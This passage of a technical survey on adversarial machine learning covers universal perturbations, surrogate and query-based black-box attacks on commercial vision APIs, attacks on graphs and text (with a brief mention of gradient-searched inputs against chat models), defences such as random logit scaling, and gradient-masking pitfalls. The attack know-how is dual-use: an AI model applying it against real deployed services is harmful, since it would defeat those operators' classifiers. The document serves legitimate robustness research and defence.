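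The abstract reports "much higher fooling rates" than other universal attacks on ImageNet networks, and good transfer between models, but gives no numbers. Numbers are available for the texture experiments, in which Deng and Karam trained four networks on each of six datasets of materials and textures, then attacked all 24 classifiers with an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. They computed the perturbations from 231 to 9,381 training images, depending on the dataset, and measured fooling rates on separate test images.

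One of the rival methods, generative adversarial perturbation (GAP), trains a second network to turn a fixed random pattern into a universal perturbation, rather than optimising δ directly. The table gives fooling rates averaged over the four networks. For GAP, it uses the stronger version, which raises the loss for the true label.

| Dataset | DeepFool loop | GAP | Stochastic PGD | UPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
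| MINC (materials) | 71.5% | 94.4% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| GTOS (ground surfaces) | 37.3% | 75.6% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| DTD (describable textures) | 33.5% | 80.9% | 79.5% | 78.7% |
| 4DLF (light-field images of materials) | 78.1% | 87.8% | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| FMD (Flickr photographs of materials) | 50.8% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| KTH (texture samples) | 55.4% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 78.4% |

The stochastic PGD figure for GTOS comes from a second texture paper by Deng and Karam. The first paper gives 68.3% because it lists a different result for one of the four networks.

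UPGD beat the DeepFool loop on every dataset, by 8 to 45 percentage points. It beat stochastic PGD on three datasets and lost to it on the other three. The average fooling rate over all six was 81.8% for UPGD, 82.3% for stochastic PGD and 84.1% for GAP. The comparison favoured UPGD, because Deng and Karam tuned its settings to maximise the fooling rate but ran the other methods with default settings. Most of UPGD's advantage over the DeepFool loop therefore seems to come from following the model's loss, which stochastic PGD also does.

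### A separate limit for each spatial frequency

An L∞ limit of 10 applies equally to all patterns, but people notice some patterns more easily than others. In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Deng and Karam replace the single limit with 64 limits, one for each spatial frequency. They divide the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and use the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform shade to a fine checkerboard.

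The limit on each pattern's weight comes from a model of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a viewer can detect, for a screen 60 cm away. For the ImageNet experiments, Deng and Karam doubled these values, which gave limits between 6.3 and 68.8. The uniform pattern could shift a whole block by about 4.3 grey levels, while the finest pattern could change single pixels by up to about 16.5. To project a perturbation, the attacker transforms it, clips each weight to its limit and transforms it back. Because the transform preserves Euclidean distances, the result is the nearest point within the 64 limits.

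Deng and Karam first added this budget to the DeepFool loop. They tested it with all frequencies and with only the middle and high ones, and obtained these fooling rates on ImageNet:

| Network | Ordinary L∞ budget | Middle and high frequencies | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| VGG-19 | 86.6% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
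| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception v3 | 55.1% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The perturbations also transferred better to other networks. Those made for ResNet-152 fooled four others on an average of 52% of images with the ordinary budget and 71% with middle and high frequencies.

The budgets are not the same size, however. With every pattern at its limit, the root-mean-square change would be about 23.5 grey levels per pixel, while an L∞ budget of 10 limits it to 10. The frequency-tuned attack may therefore succeed partly because it can make larger changes. Deng and Karam argue that viewers notice these changes less. They describe the version without low frequencies as nearly imperceptible, but they base this on example images, not on tests with viewers.

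In their second texture paper, *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020), Deng and Karam applied the idea to GAP, stochastic PGD and UPGD. This time they scaled the limits for low and high frequencies separately, and on most datasets they set the low-frequency multiplier to zero. The average fooling rate over the six datasets rose from 81.8% to 87.2% for UPGD and from 82.3% to 86.4% for stochastic PGD. They chose the multipliers for each dataset, and on three datasets they used different values for one of the networks, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

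They also measured how well perturbations from one dataset work on another, using GAP with and without the frequency limits. Averaged over the datasets that supplied the perturbations, the limits raised the fooling rate on DTD from 50% to 74% but lowered it on MINC from 55% to 42%.

### Noisy gradients and newer methods

Stochastic PGD has a weakness when the batches are small. Each batch gives a different gradient, and sign steps discard the size of every entry. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, illustrate this with two successive gradients for the same four pixels:

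(−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01)

The two sign steps are (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), which sum to (0, 2, 2, 0). The first and last pixels therefore end up unchanged, although they have by far the largest gradients. The gradients themselves sum to (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), so taking the sign after adding them increases all four pixels.

Larger batches give steadier gradients, but Liu and colleagues found that the fooling rate fell again when the batch was too large. They suggest that large batches lead to sharp peaks of the loss, where a slight change in the image or model makes the perturbation much less effective. The idea comes from research on training, where large batches tend to produce networks that do worse on new data.

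Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), is meant to combine the benefits of both. It takes many small-batch sign steps on a temporary copy of δ, adds up their gradients, and then takes one sign step on the real δ. On five ImageNet networks with an L∞ budget of 10, SGA had an average fooling rate of 95.9%, compared with 82.5% for the DeepFool loop. It also uses more computation than stochastic PGD. For the VGG networks and ResNet-152, each real step of SGA used 1,000 image gradients, compared with 250 for stochastic PGD, so some of its advantage may come from the extra gradients.

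*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DM-UAP, a method that deliberately makes the attacker's task harder. For each batch, it first adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, then adjusts the images to lower it further. Finally, it updates δ to raise the altered model's loss on the altered images. The permitted adjustments start small and grow during the attack. A perturbation that works against many slightly different models should depend less on the details of any one of them. With ten steps for the weights and ten for the images, each update of δ takes about 21 gradient computations.

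With 10,000 images, this brought almost no measurable gain. DM-UAP averaged a fooling rate of 95.92% on the same five networks. Zhang and colleagues list SGA at 94.98%, but Liu and colleagues had reported 95.93% for it. Fooling rates on these older networks are now so high that they hardly distinguish the best methods. The difference is much clearer when the attacker has only 500 images, where Zhang and colleagues report an average increase of 12.1% in the fooling rate over the best earlier method.

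Some attacks need no real images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) classifies methods by whether they use training data and by whether they train a generator or optimise the perturbation directly. Without training images, an attacker can't increase the network's loss on them, so the attacker usually tries to disturb the network's hidden layers instead. For instance, *TRM-UAP* (2023) uses artificial images to optimise a perturbation that increases positive activations and reduces negative ones. Deng and Karam describe data-free attacks as weaker than those that use training images.

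### Why one perturbation can fool most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to the shape of the decision boundaries. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one that changes the label. On ImageNet, that would mean an L2 length of about 20,000 for most images, ten times the budget they used.

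To see whether the directions were related, they found a minimal perturbation for each of many validation images on CaffeNet. Each perturbation points straight at the decision boundary near its image. Most lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images. The table shows how often perturbations with an L2 length of 2,000 fooled the network.

| Perturbation | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
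| Random direction among all pixels | 10% |
| Random direction within the 100 main boundary directions | 38% |
| DeepFool loop | 85% |

The 38% comes from images that were not used to find the 100 directions, which supports the idea that boundaries near different images are oriented similarly. It also helps explain why a few hundred images are enough to compute a perturbation that works on thousands of others.

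A universal perturbation shifted GoogLeNet's predictions for most classes towards a small number of dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

*Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) offers a different explanation. It treats the image and the perturbation as two separate inputs and measures how strongly the logits for their sum correlate with the logits for each alone. It concludes that a universal perturbation contains dominant features, and that the images behave like noise added to it. This would explain the dominant labels, because the network would be recognising the perturbation as an object and largely ignoring the image. The paper also uses this idea in a targeted attack that computes a universal perturbation for a chosen class from unrelated images.

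The two explanations are compatible, since a strong feature that pushes every image towards the same class would also give the boundaries near those images similar orientations. Neither explains why ordinary training produces such features. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) found that training ResNet-50 networks on images with altered textures, which forces them to rely more on shape, did little to protect them. This counts against one plausible cause, the tendency of ImageNet networks to rely on texture more than shape, which had seemed likely because universal perturbations often look like textures.

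### Universal adversarial training

The simplest defence is to train on images that contain universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes, adding one of the ten to about half of the images. A new perturbation, computed for the retrained network, still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not help.

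Shafahi and colleagues instead let the perturbation change throughout training. For each batch, they update the weights once to lower the loss on x + δ, then take one sign step on δ to raise that loss and project the result. They keep δ for the next batch instead of starting again, so it gradually adapts to the changing network. The method takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes both gradients in the same backward pass and adds almost no time.

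The table compares CIFAR-10 networks under a universal attack with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Two of them were trained on perturbations computed separately for each image.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| FGSM for each image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD for each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
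| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

On ImageNet, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 56.4% to 49.5%.

This protection does not extend to attacks computed separately for each image. When Shafahi and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on each image, the universally trained CIFAR-10 network was only 17.2% accurate. But a model that resists every perturbation within a budget on each image also resists universal perturbations within that budget, because a universal perturbation is one of those allowed for each image.

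Universal training can also fail against other universal attacks. Deng and Karam applied it to their texture classifiers, which then averaged 71.9% accuracy on unaltered images. Perturbations made for the undefended networks lowered that average to 59.1% with UPGD, 56.2% with stochastic PGD and 44.0% with frequency-tuned GAP. Perturbations made for the defended networks did far more damage. On MINC, GAP with the ordinary L∞ budget reduced average accuracy from 78.6% to 17.7%, and the frequency-tuned version reduced all four networks to below 6%.

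## Attacks without the model's gradient, and attacks on graphs and text

PGD needs the input gradient at every step and an input that can change by a small amount along that gradient. A company that sells predictions online keeps its model's weights private, so an attacker who is a customer cannot run backpropagation on the model. Graphs and text don't meet the second requirement, because an attacker can brighten a pixel by 3% but cannot add 3% of an edge to a graph or replace a word with half of another word.

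### Training a copy and attacking it

An attacker who cannot see the target's gradient can compute one on a surrogate model instead. The 2013 evasion attack did this with files from the same collection as the target's training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that advantage. Their attacker has no large training set, does not know the target's design and sees only the label that the target gives each input. The attack has six steps:

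1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a type of model that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
5. For each input x, create another, x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_c(x)), where F_c is the surrogate's output for the class c that the target chose.
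6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then run FGSM or another gradient attack on the surrogate and send the results to the target.

Step 5 looks like FGSM but is used to choose informative queries. Each new input lies in a direction where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so its label helps locate the target's decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

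Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. The table shows how often three commercial services misclassified MNIST digits that had been perturbed using FGSM on the surrogate, with an L∞ budget of 0.3.

| Target | Surrogate and starting data | Labels requested | Target's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, 150 MNIST digits | 9,600 | 84.2% |
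| MetaMind | Neural network, 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.7% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, 100 MNIST digits | 800 | 96.2% |
| Google | Logistic regression, 100 MNIST digits | 800 | 88.9% |

These rates include digits that the targets misread before the attack, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. A change of 0.3 per pixel is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why such a simple surrogate worked so well.

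The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate. The one trained from the trackpad digits labelled only 67% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The method also applies to targets without a gradient, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that surrogates matched over 80% of the labels given by neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Decision trees were harder to copy, and in tests by Papernot and colleagues, neural-network surrogates matched only about 50% to 63% of a tree's labels.

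Papernot and colleagues describe the surrogate's architecture as having limited impact, but in their results it seems to matter at some values of ε. At ε = 0.4, a surrogate with the same design as the target produced a 76% error rate, while eight other designs produced between 43% and 66%. Removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

Doubling the set of inputs each round would require 102,400 labels after ten rounds from 100 digits. If the attacker instead generates new inputs from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round after the third, the total falls to 3,600. Combining this with a periodic reversal of the sign of λ raised the Google model's error rate to 97.7% with 2,000 labels, compared with 92.1% for the plain method with 6,400.

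An attacker can also use a surrogate to get around a defence that hides the target's gradient. Papernot and colleagues found that FGSM failed when run directly on networks protected by defensive distillation, but succeeded through a surrogate at every distillation temperature they tried. The surrogate had learned the target's labels without the distillation that made the target's gradients useless.

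### Why adversarial examples transfer

Papernot et al. and Dong et al. both attribute transfer between models to similar decision boundaries. Papernot et al. also found that the surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's. The linear explanation and shared non-robust features could explain this similarity, but an attack can work even if the gradients don't match closely.

For the earlier gradient g = (4, −2, 2, 1) and an L∞ budget of 0.1, the best step raises the estimated loss by 0.9. If a surrogate gives the wrong sign for the third pixel, the step becomes (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which still raises the estimated loss by 0.5.

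Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured how much error in the gradient's signs an attack can tolerate. They took one FGSM step with ε = 0.05 on ImageNet images, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. About 60% of the signs were correct, since half of the random ones match by chance. By the linear estimate, this step raises the loss only a fifth as much as a step with every sign correct, yet it fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

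Transfer is less reliable on large image tasks, particularly for targeted attacks, which require the target to make the same mistake as the surrogate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite an attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

The choice of surrogate also matters, and transfer can work better in one direction than the other. In Dong and colleagues' tests with momentum, examples made for Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 69.8% of the time, compared with 48.0% in the opposite direction. Attacking several surrogates at once can help, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Dong and colleagues average the surrogates' logits and attack the result, which they found more effective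 than averaging the probabilities or losses.

### Estimating the gradient from the model's scores

If the target returns probabilities as well as labels, the attacker can measure its gradient directly. The method is to raise one pixel slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is an image with 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. For example, if h is 0.01 and the two losses are 0.70 and 0.66, the slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2. This two-sided formula takes two queries per pixel, so a full gradient for a 28 by 28 digit takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single PGD step takes 536,406 queries.

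The attacker can use the margin loss even when the target model returns probabilities instead of logits. The softmax denominator cancels, so the difference between two classes' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues) reduces the number of queries by changing random groups of eight pixels together. The two queries give the average slope of the group, which the attacker assigns to all eight pixels. For instance, if a group had two pixels with slopes 3 and −1, both would get a slope of 1, which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. The table shows untargeted results with L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale) for CIFAR-10.

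| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every pixel | 92.9% | 1,568 | 86.0% | 6,144 |
| One step, groups of eight | 61.5% | 196 | 66.8% | 768 |
| Repeated steps, every pixel | 100% | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 |
| Repeated steps, groups of eight | 98.4% | 8,000 | 99.0% | 7,680 |

Grouping pixels considerably weakens a single-step attack but hardly affects an iterative one. New random groups at each step make it less likely that the same pixels keep getting the wrong sign.

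Estimating the gradient by measuring every pixel worked about as well as using the true gradient. On an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples, the iterative attack succeeded 76.5% of the time with estimated gradients and 78.5% with true ones. Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's detector of sexual content, using about 200 queries per image, and succeeded on 20 of 21 images.

Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places cut the attack's success rate to at most 28.0%, because small changes to a pixel often left the rounded values unchanged. The test kept the attack's existing settings, so an attacker who used larger changes might do better.

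### Measuring along random directions

The attacker can also change every pixel at once in a random direction u. The difference in loss then gives the slope along u, which is approximately g·u. Multiplying this slope by u and averaging over n directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

g ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ [L(x + h·uⱼ) − L(x − h·uⱼ)] / 2h · uⱼ

Suppose the true gradient for two pixels is (2, −1). Along u = (1, 1) the slope is 1, which contributes (1, 1). Along u = (1, −1) the slope is 3, which contributes (3, −3). The average of the two contributions is (2, −1), the true gradient.

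The estimate is exact here because two perpendicular directions cover both pixels. For a real image, an attacker uses far fewer directions than there are pixels, so the estimate is rough. With 25 directions and 268,203 pixel values, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about 0.01. PGD can still make progress over many steps, because the errors at each step point in different directions and partly cancel. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found that the distribution used to draw the random directions made little difference.

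Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD with momentum on estimates of this kind, using 25 random directions and their opposites for each estimate. They attacked Inception v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a random target class for each image. The attack needed many more queries when the model returned less information.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All the probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
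| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

With all the probabilities, the whole attack typically took about 2% of the queries needed to measure one full gradient pixel by pixel.

The other two attacks start from a picture of the target class and gradually move it towards the original image, keeping the target label at the top. An attacker who sees only labels also needs a substitute for the missing score, so Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to the image 50 times and count how often the target label stays at the top. Each of the 50 points in a gradient estimate needs its own count, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries.

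Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 if the attacker saw all the probabilities and $6,500 if the attacker saw only labels. In a single demonstration with a perturbation budget of 0.1, Ilyas and colleagues also made Google's Cloud Vision service, which returns scores for only some labels, identify a picture of skiers as a dog.

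### Using what the attacker already knows

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that the random-direction estimate is close to the best possible when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. In practice, the attacker does know something, because gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Their "bandit" attack therefore carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next and uses the same value for every pixel in each square tile.

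In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L∞ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, the earlier random-direction attack failed on 22.2% of images and used an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded. The bandit attack failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117 queries. These averages understate the improvement because the bandit attack also succeeded on harder images. On the images where the earlier attack succeeded, the bandit attack averaged only 703 queries.

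Newer attacks often search for a perturbation instead of estimating the gradient. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that its attack had about 4% higher success than the bandit attack and used 30% fewer queries. In the same test, white-box PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images in 20 steps. Square attack, another search method, adds square patches of noise and keeps a patch if it lowers the true class's score relative to the other classes' scores. In a 2026 comparison on an undefended ImageNet network, it succeeded every time with an average of 74 queries, while the random-direction attack needed about 1,400.

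### Scaling the logits at random

The 2026 comparison comes from *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), a paper on a defence against these attacks. The defence multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number m each time someone queries the model. The highest logit stays highest, so the label never changes, but the probabilities do. For the earlier pig picture, with logits 3, 1 and 0, the probability of "pig" is 0.84 without scaling, 0.63 with m = 0.5 and 0.98 with m = 2. An attacker who compares two queries therefore sees mostly the effect of m rather than that of the altered pixels.

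*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) had already explored randomising a model's output to disrupt gradient estimates. Random scaling preserves accuracy, whereas the other randomised defences in the 2026 tests lowered it by up to four percentage points.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested six score-based attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network. The table gives success rates for five of the attacks on ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

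| Attack | No defence | m between 0.5 and 10 | m between 0.5 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions (NES) | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

The sixth attack changes only a few pixels. When it had 300 pixels to change, its success rate on ImageNet fell from 100% to 60.8% under the wider range of m.

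An attacker who knows about the defence can repeat each query and average the answers. On a CIFAR-10 network with the wider range of m, averaging ten answers raised Square attack's success rate from about 36% to 43%, and averaging 100 raised it to 73%. The defence makes attacks need more queries but does not stop an attacker willing to make them. It also makes the model's confidence less reliable, which matters in uses such as medical diagnosis.

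An attacker may be able to counter the defence more directly by using the difference-of-logits ratio as the loss, since it doesn't depend on m. In the threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues, the attacker receives the scaled logits and could compute this ratio from a single query. They don't report testing such a loss or attacks through a surrogate. They acknowledge that the defence has little effect on attacks that use only labels, such as the surrogate attack of Papernot and colleagues.

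They attacked a rival defence, AAA, which distorts the model's scores in a fixed way to lead attackers in the wrong direction. Square attack succeeded against AAA 45.8% of the time, but an adaptive version that reversed direction after ten steps without progress succeeded 81.4% of the time.

### Why small steps fail on graphs and text

Even a white-box attacker has trouble when the input consists of discrete values. A program usually stores a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, as a table A in which an entry is 1 if two nodes share an edge and 0 if they don't. A PGD step might change an entry from 0 to 0.03, which doesn't correspond to a real graph, and rounding the entry back to 0 undoes the step. Image files also store whole numbers, but each value has 256 levels, so rounding changes it by at most half a level.

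Text has the same problem. A language network represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. PGD can shift an embedding slightly, but the new point will almost never be the embedding of an actual word. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) mentions a method that perturbs the embeddings and then looks for the nearest legitimate text. But if the perturbation is small, the nearest word may be the original one.

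The gradient still exists in both cases, because the network's formula accepts fractions even if the application does not. A graph convolutional network, for example, updates the features H of all the nodes at each layer by

H_next = σ(Â·H·W)

where Â is a matrix derived from the table of edges, W contains the learned weights and σ is a non-linear function. Each node thus combines its own features with those of its neighbours, and backpropagation shows how the loss would respond to a change in any edge.

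### Scoring swaps with the gradient

One remedy is to use the gradient only to rank the changes that are allowed. For an edge, the estimated change in loss is the gradient multiplied by the only possible move, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0:

score = (1 − 2Aᵢⱼ) · ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ

If no edge connects two nodes and the gradient for that pair is 0.8, adding an edge raises the estimated loss by 0.8. If an edge exists and the gradient is −0.5, removing it raises the estimated loss by 0.5. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible edges, and one backward pass computes the gradient for all of them. In their review, Xu and colleagues cite work by Zügner and others in which changing only a couple of edges misled a graph network. They point out that financial companies use such networks to decide which customers to trust.

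The same calculation works for words. Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "The film was good" as positive, and the vocabulary for the last word is "good", "decent" and "fine". The gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding is g = (−2, 1). The score of each swap is g·(new embedding − old embedding):

| Word | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Estimated change in loss |
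|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| decent | (0.4, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.3) | 1.5 |
| fine | (0.7, −0.6) | (−0.3, −0.8) | −0.2 |

The attacker therefore tries "decent". The gradient is reliable only for small changes and a swap is a large one, so the attacker should run the model on the new sentence to check that the loss has risen. Because a swap's score can be misleading, it helps to test the few best swaps this way.

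A method by Ebrahimi and others attacks text by changing single characters. Xu, He and colleagues write that it uses the gradient to find the important characters, then searches for the most damaging changes to them, and that the resulting typos can fool text classifiers and dialogue systems. Researchers have also used gradients to search for inputs that attack chat models.

### Relaxing the choice to a probability

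The other remedy is to run PGD on word probabilities and choose real words at the end. In the example, the attacker starts with probabilities (1, 0, 0) for "good", "decent" and "fine", and gives the network the average of the three embeddings weighted by these probabilities. The gradient with respect to each probability is the dot product of g and that word's embedding, which gives (−1.8, −0.3, −2.0).

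A step of 0.2 times this gradient gives (0.64, −0.06, −0.40). These are not valid probabilities, so the attacker projects them onto the nearest valid set, (0.85, 0.15, 0). If the gradient stays the same, each further step moves another 0.15 from "good" to "decent", and after four steps the probabilities are (0.40, 0.60, 0). The attacker then draws several sentences at random from these probabilities and keeps one that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker has to draw actual words because the network may respond differently to an average of two words than to either word alone.

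An attacker can treat edges in the same way, by giving each one a probability of being changed and then sampling which edges to change. The attacker discards any sample that changes too many edges.

Xu, He and colleagues developed a general version, called PCAA, for any input made of categories. It replaces the weighted average with random draws that are close to a single category but still let the gradient pass through. Each step averages the gradients from several draws to raise the expected loss. To discourage changing too many features, PCAA adds a penalty when the sum of −log π over all features exceeds a set limit, where π is the probability that a feature keeps its original category. A word with a 0.9 probability of being kept adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a 0.4 probability adds 0.92.

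The main benefit of PCAA is that the computation it needs does not grow with the number of alternatives. Suppose an attacker may change three words and each has ten possible values. Once the gradient has identified the three most important words, trying every combination takes about 1,000 runs of the model. A greedy search, which settles one word at a time, takes about 30 but can miss changes that work only in combination. With six words, trying every combination takes about a million runs and a greedy search about 60. PCAA's computation depends on its number of steps and draws, so it may be slower than a greedy search on a short sentence. Xu, He and colleagues report that it found stronger adversarial examples than greedy search, with much less computation than trying every combination.

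### Measuring similarity without a distance between pixels

For graphs, text and other categorical data, the usual limit on an attack is the number of features it changes (the L0 norm from earlier). Xu, He and colleagues consider this the most intuitive limit, giving the example of genetic data in which only a few nucleotides mutate. But counting changes this way ignores how large each one is. Replacing "good" with "terrible" in a review changes one word, just as replacing it with "decent" does, but it reverses the review's meaning and probably its correct label.

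Attacks on text therefore also restrict which replacements are allowed, often to a list of synonyms. Like ε for images, this list is meant to limit changes so that the original label still applies. It can fail in ways that ε cannot, because whether two words are synonyms depends on context. "Fine" is a synonym of "good" in a film review but not in a sentence about parking penalties. An attack that appears to succeed may have changed what the text means, so people need to check that the original label still applies.

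## How to tell a weak attack from a robust model

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, whereas a successful attack proves a weakness, because anyone can measure the perturbation in the altered image and check the label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker therefore needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

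Robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true value. If a model has 60% accuracy under PGD, its true robust accuracy is 60% or lower, and further attacks can lower this bound but not raise it. An evaluator should combine attacks image by image. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a bound of 60%, but together they find adversarial examples for six images, so the combined bound is 40%.

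### Gradient masking and its causes

PGD can fail because the model has few adversarial examples within the budget, or because the gradient does not lead to the ones that exist. The second problem is called gradient masking. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) traces the term to Papernot and colleagues' black-box attack on defensive distillation. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes inevitable, as opposed to masking that arises during training.

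| Cause | What goes wrong | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated outputs | The true class's probability rounds to 1 | Gradient entries are exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant changes the result |
| A non-differentiable step, such as rounding or JPEG compression | The step has no useful slope | The software reports an error or returns zeros, whatever the scale of the logits |
| Randomness in the model | Each gradient belongs to one random draw | Two gradients for the same image differ |
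| A very long computation before classification | Repeated multiplication shrinks or inflates the gradient | Entries are close to zero or enormous |

Rounding is a simple example of how PGD can fail even when a model isn't robust. If a model rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6. The slope there is zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixel. But 0.66 becomes 0.7, which may change the label.

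### Nine published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed some resistance to white-box attacks, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budget each paper had set.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the new attack |
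|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the image, partly at random | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Measures distances to neighbouring inputs to detect attacks | 5% |
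| PixelDefend | Uses a generative model to clean the image | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made for an earlier model | 15% |

The datasets and perturbation budgets vary, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The last two defences did not obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed figure.

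The results in the thermometer encoding paper were a sign that its white-box attack was too weak. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had 80% accuracy under that attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. A stronger attack later reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The designers had trained the model against the weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

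### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues handle non-differentiable steps with a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards but replaces the non-differentiable step with a similar smooth function when backpropagating. If the step returns something close to its own input, as rounding and compression do, the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged.

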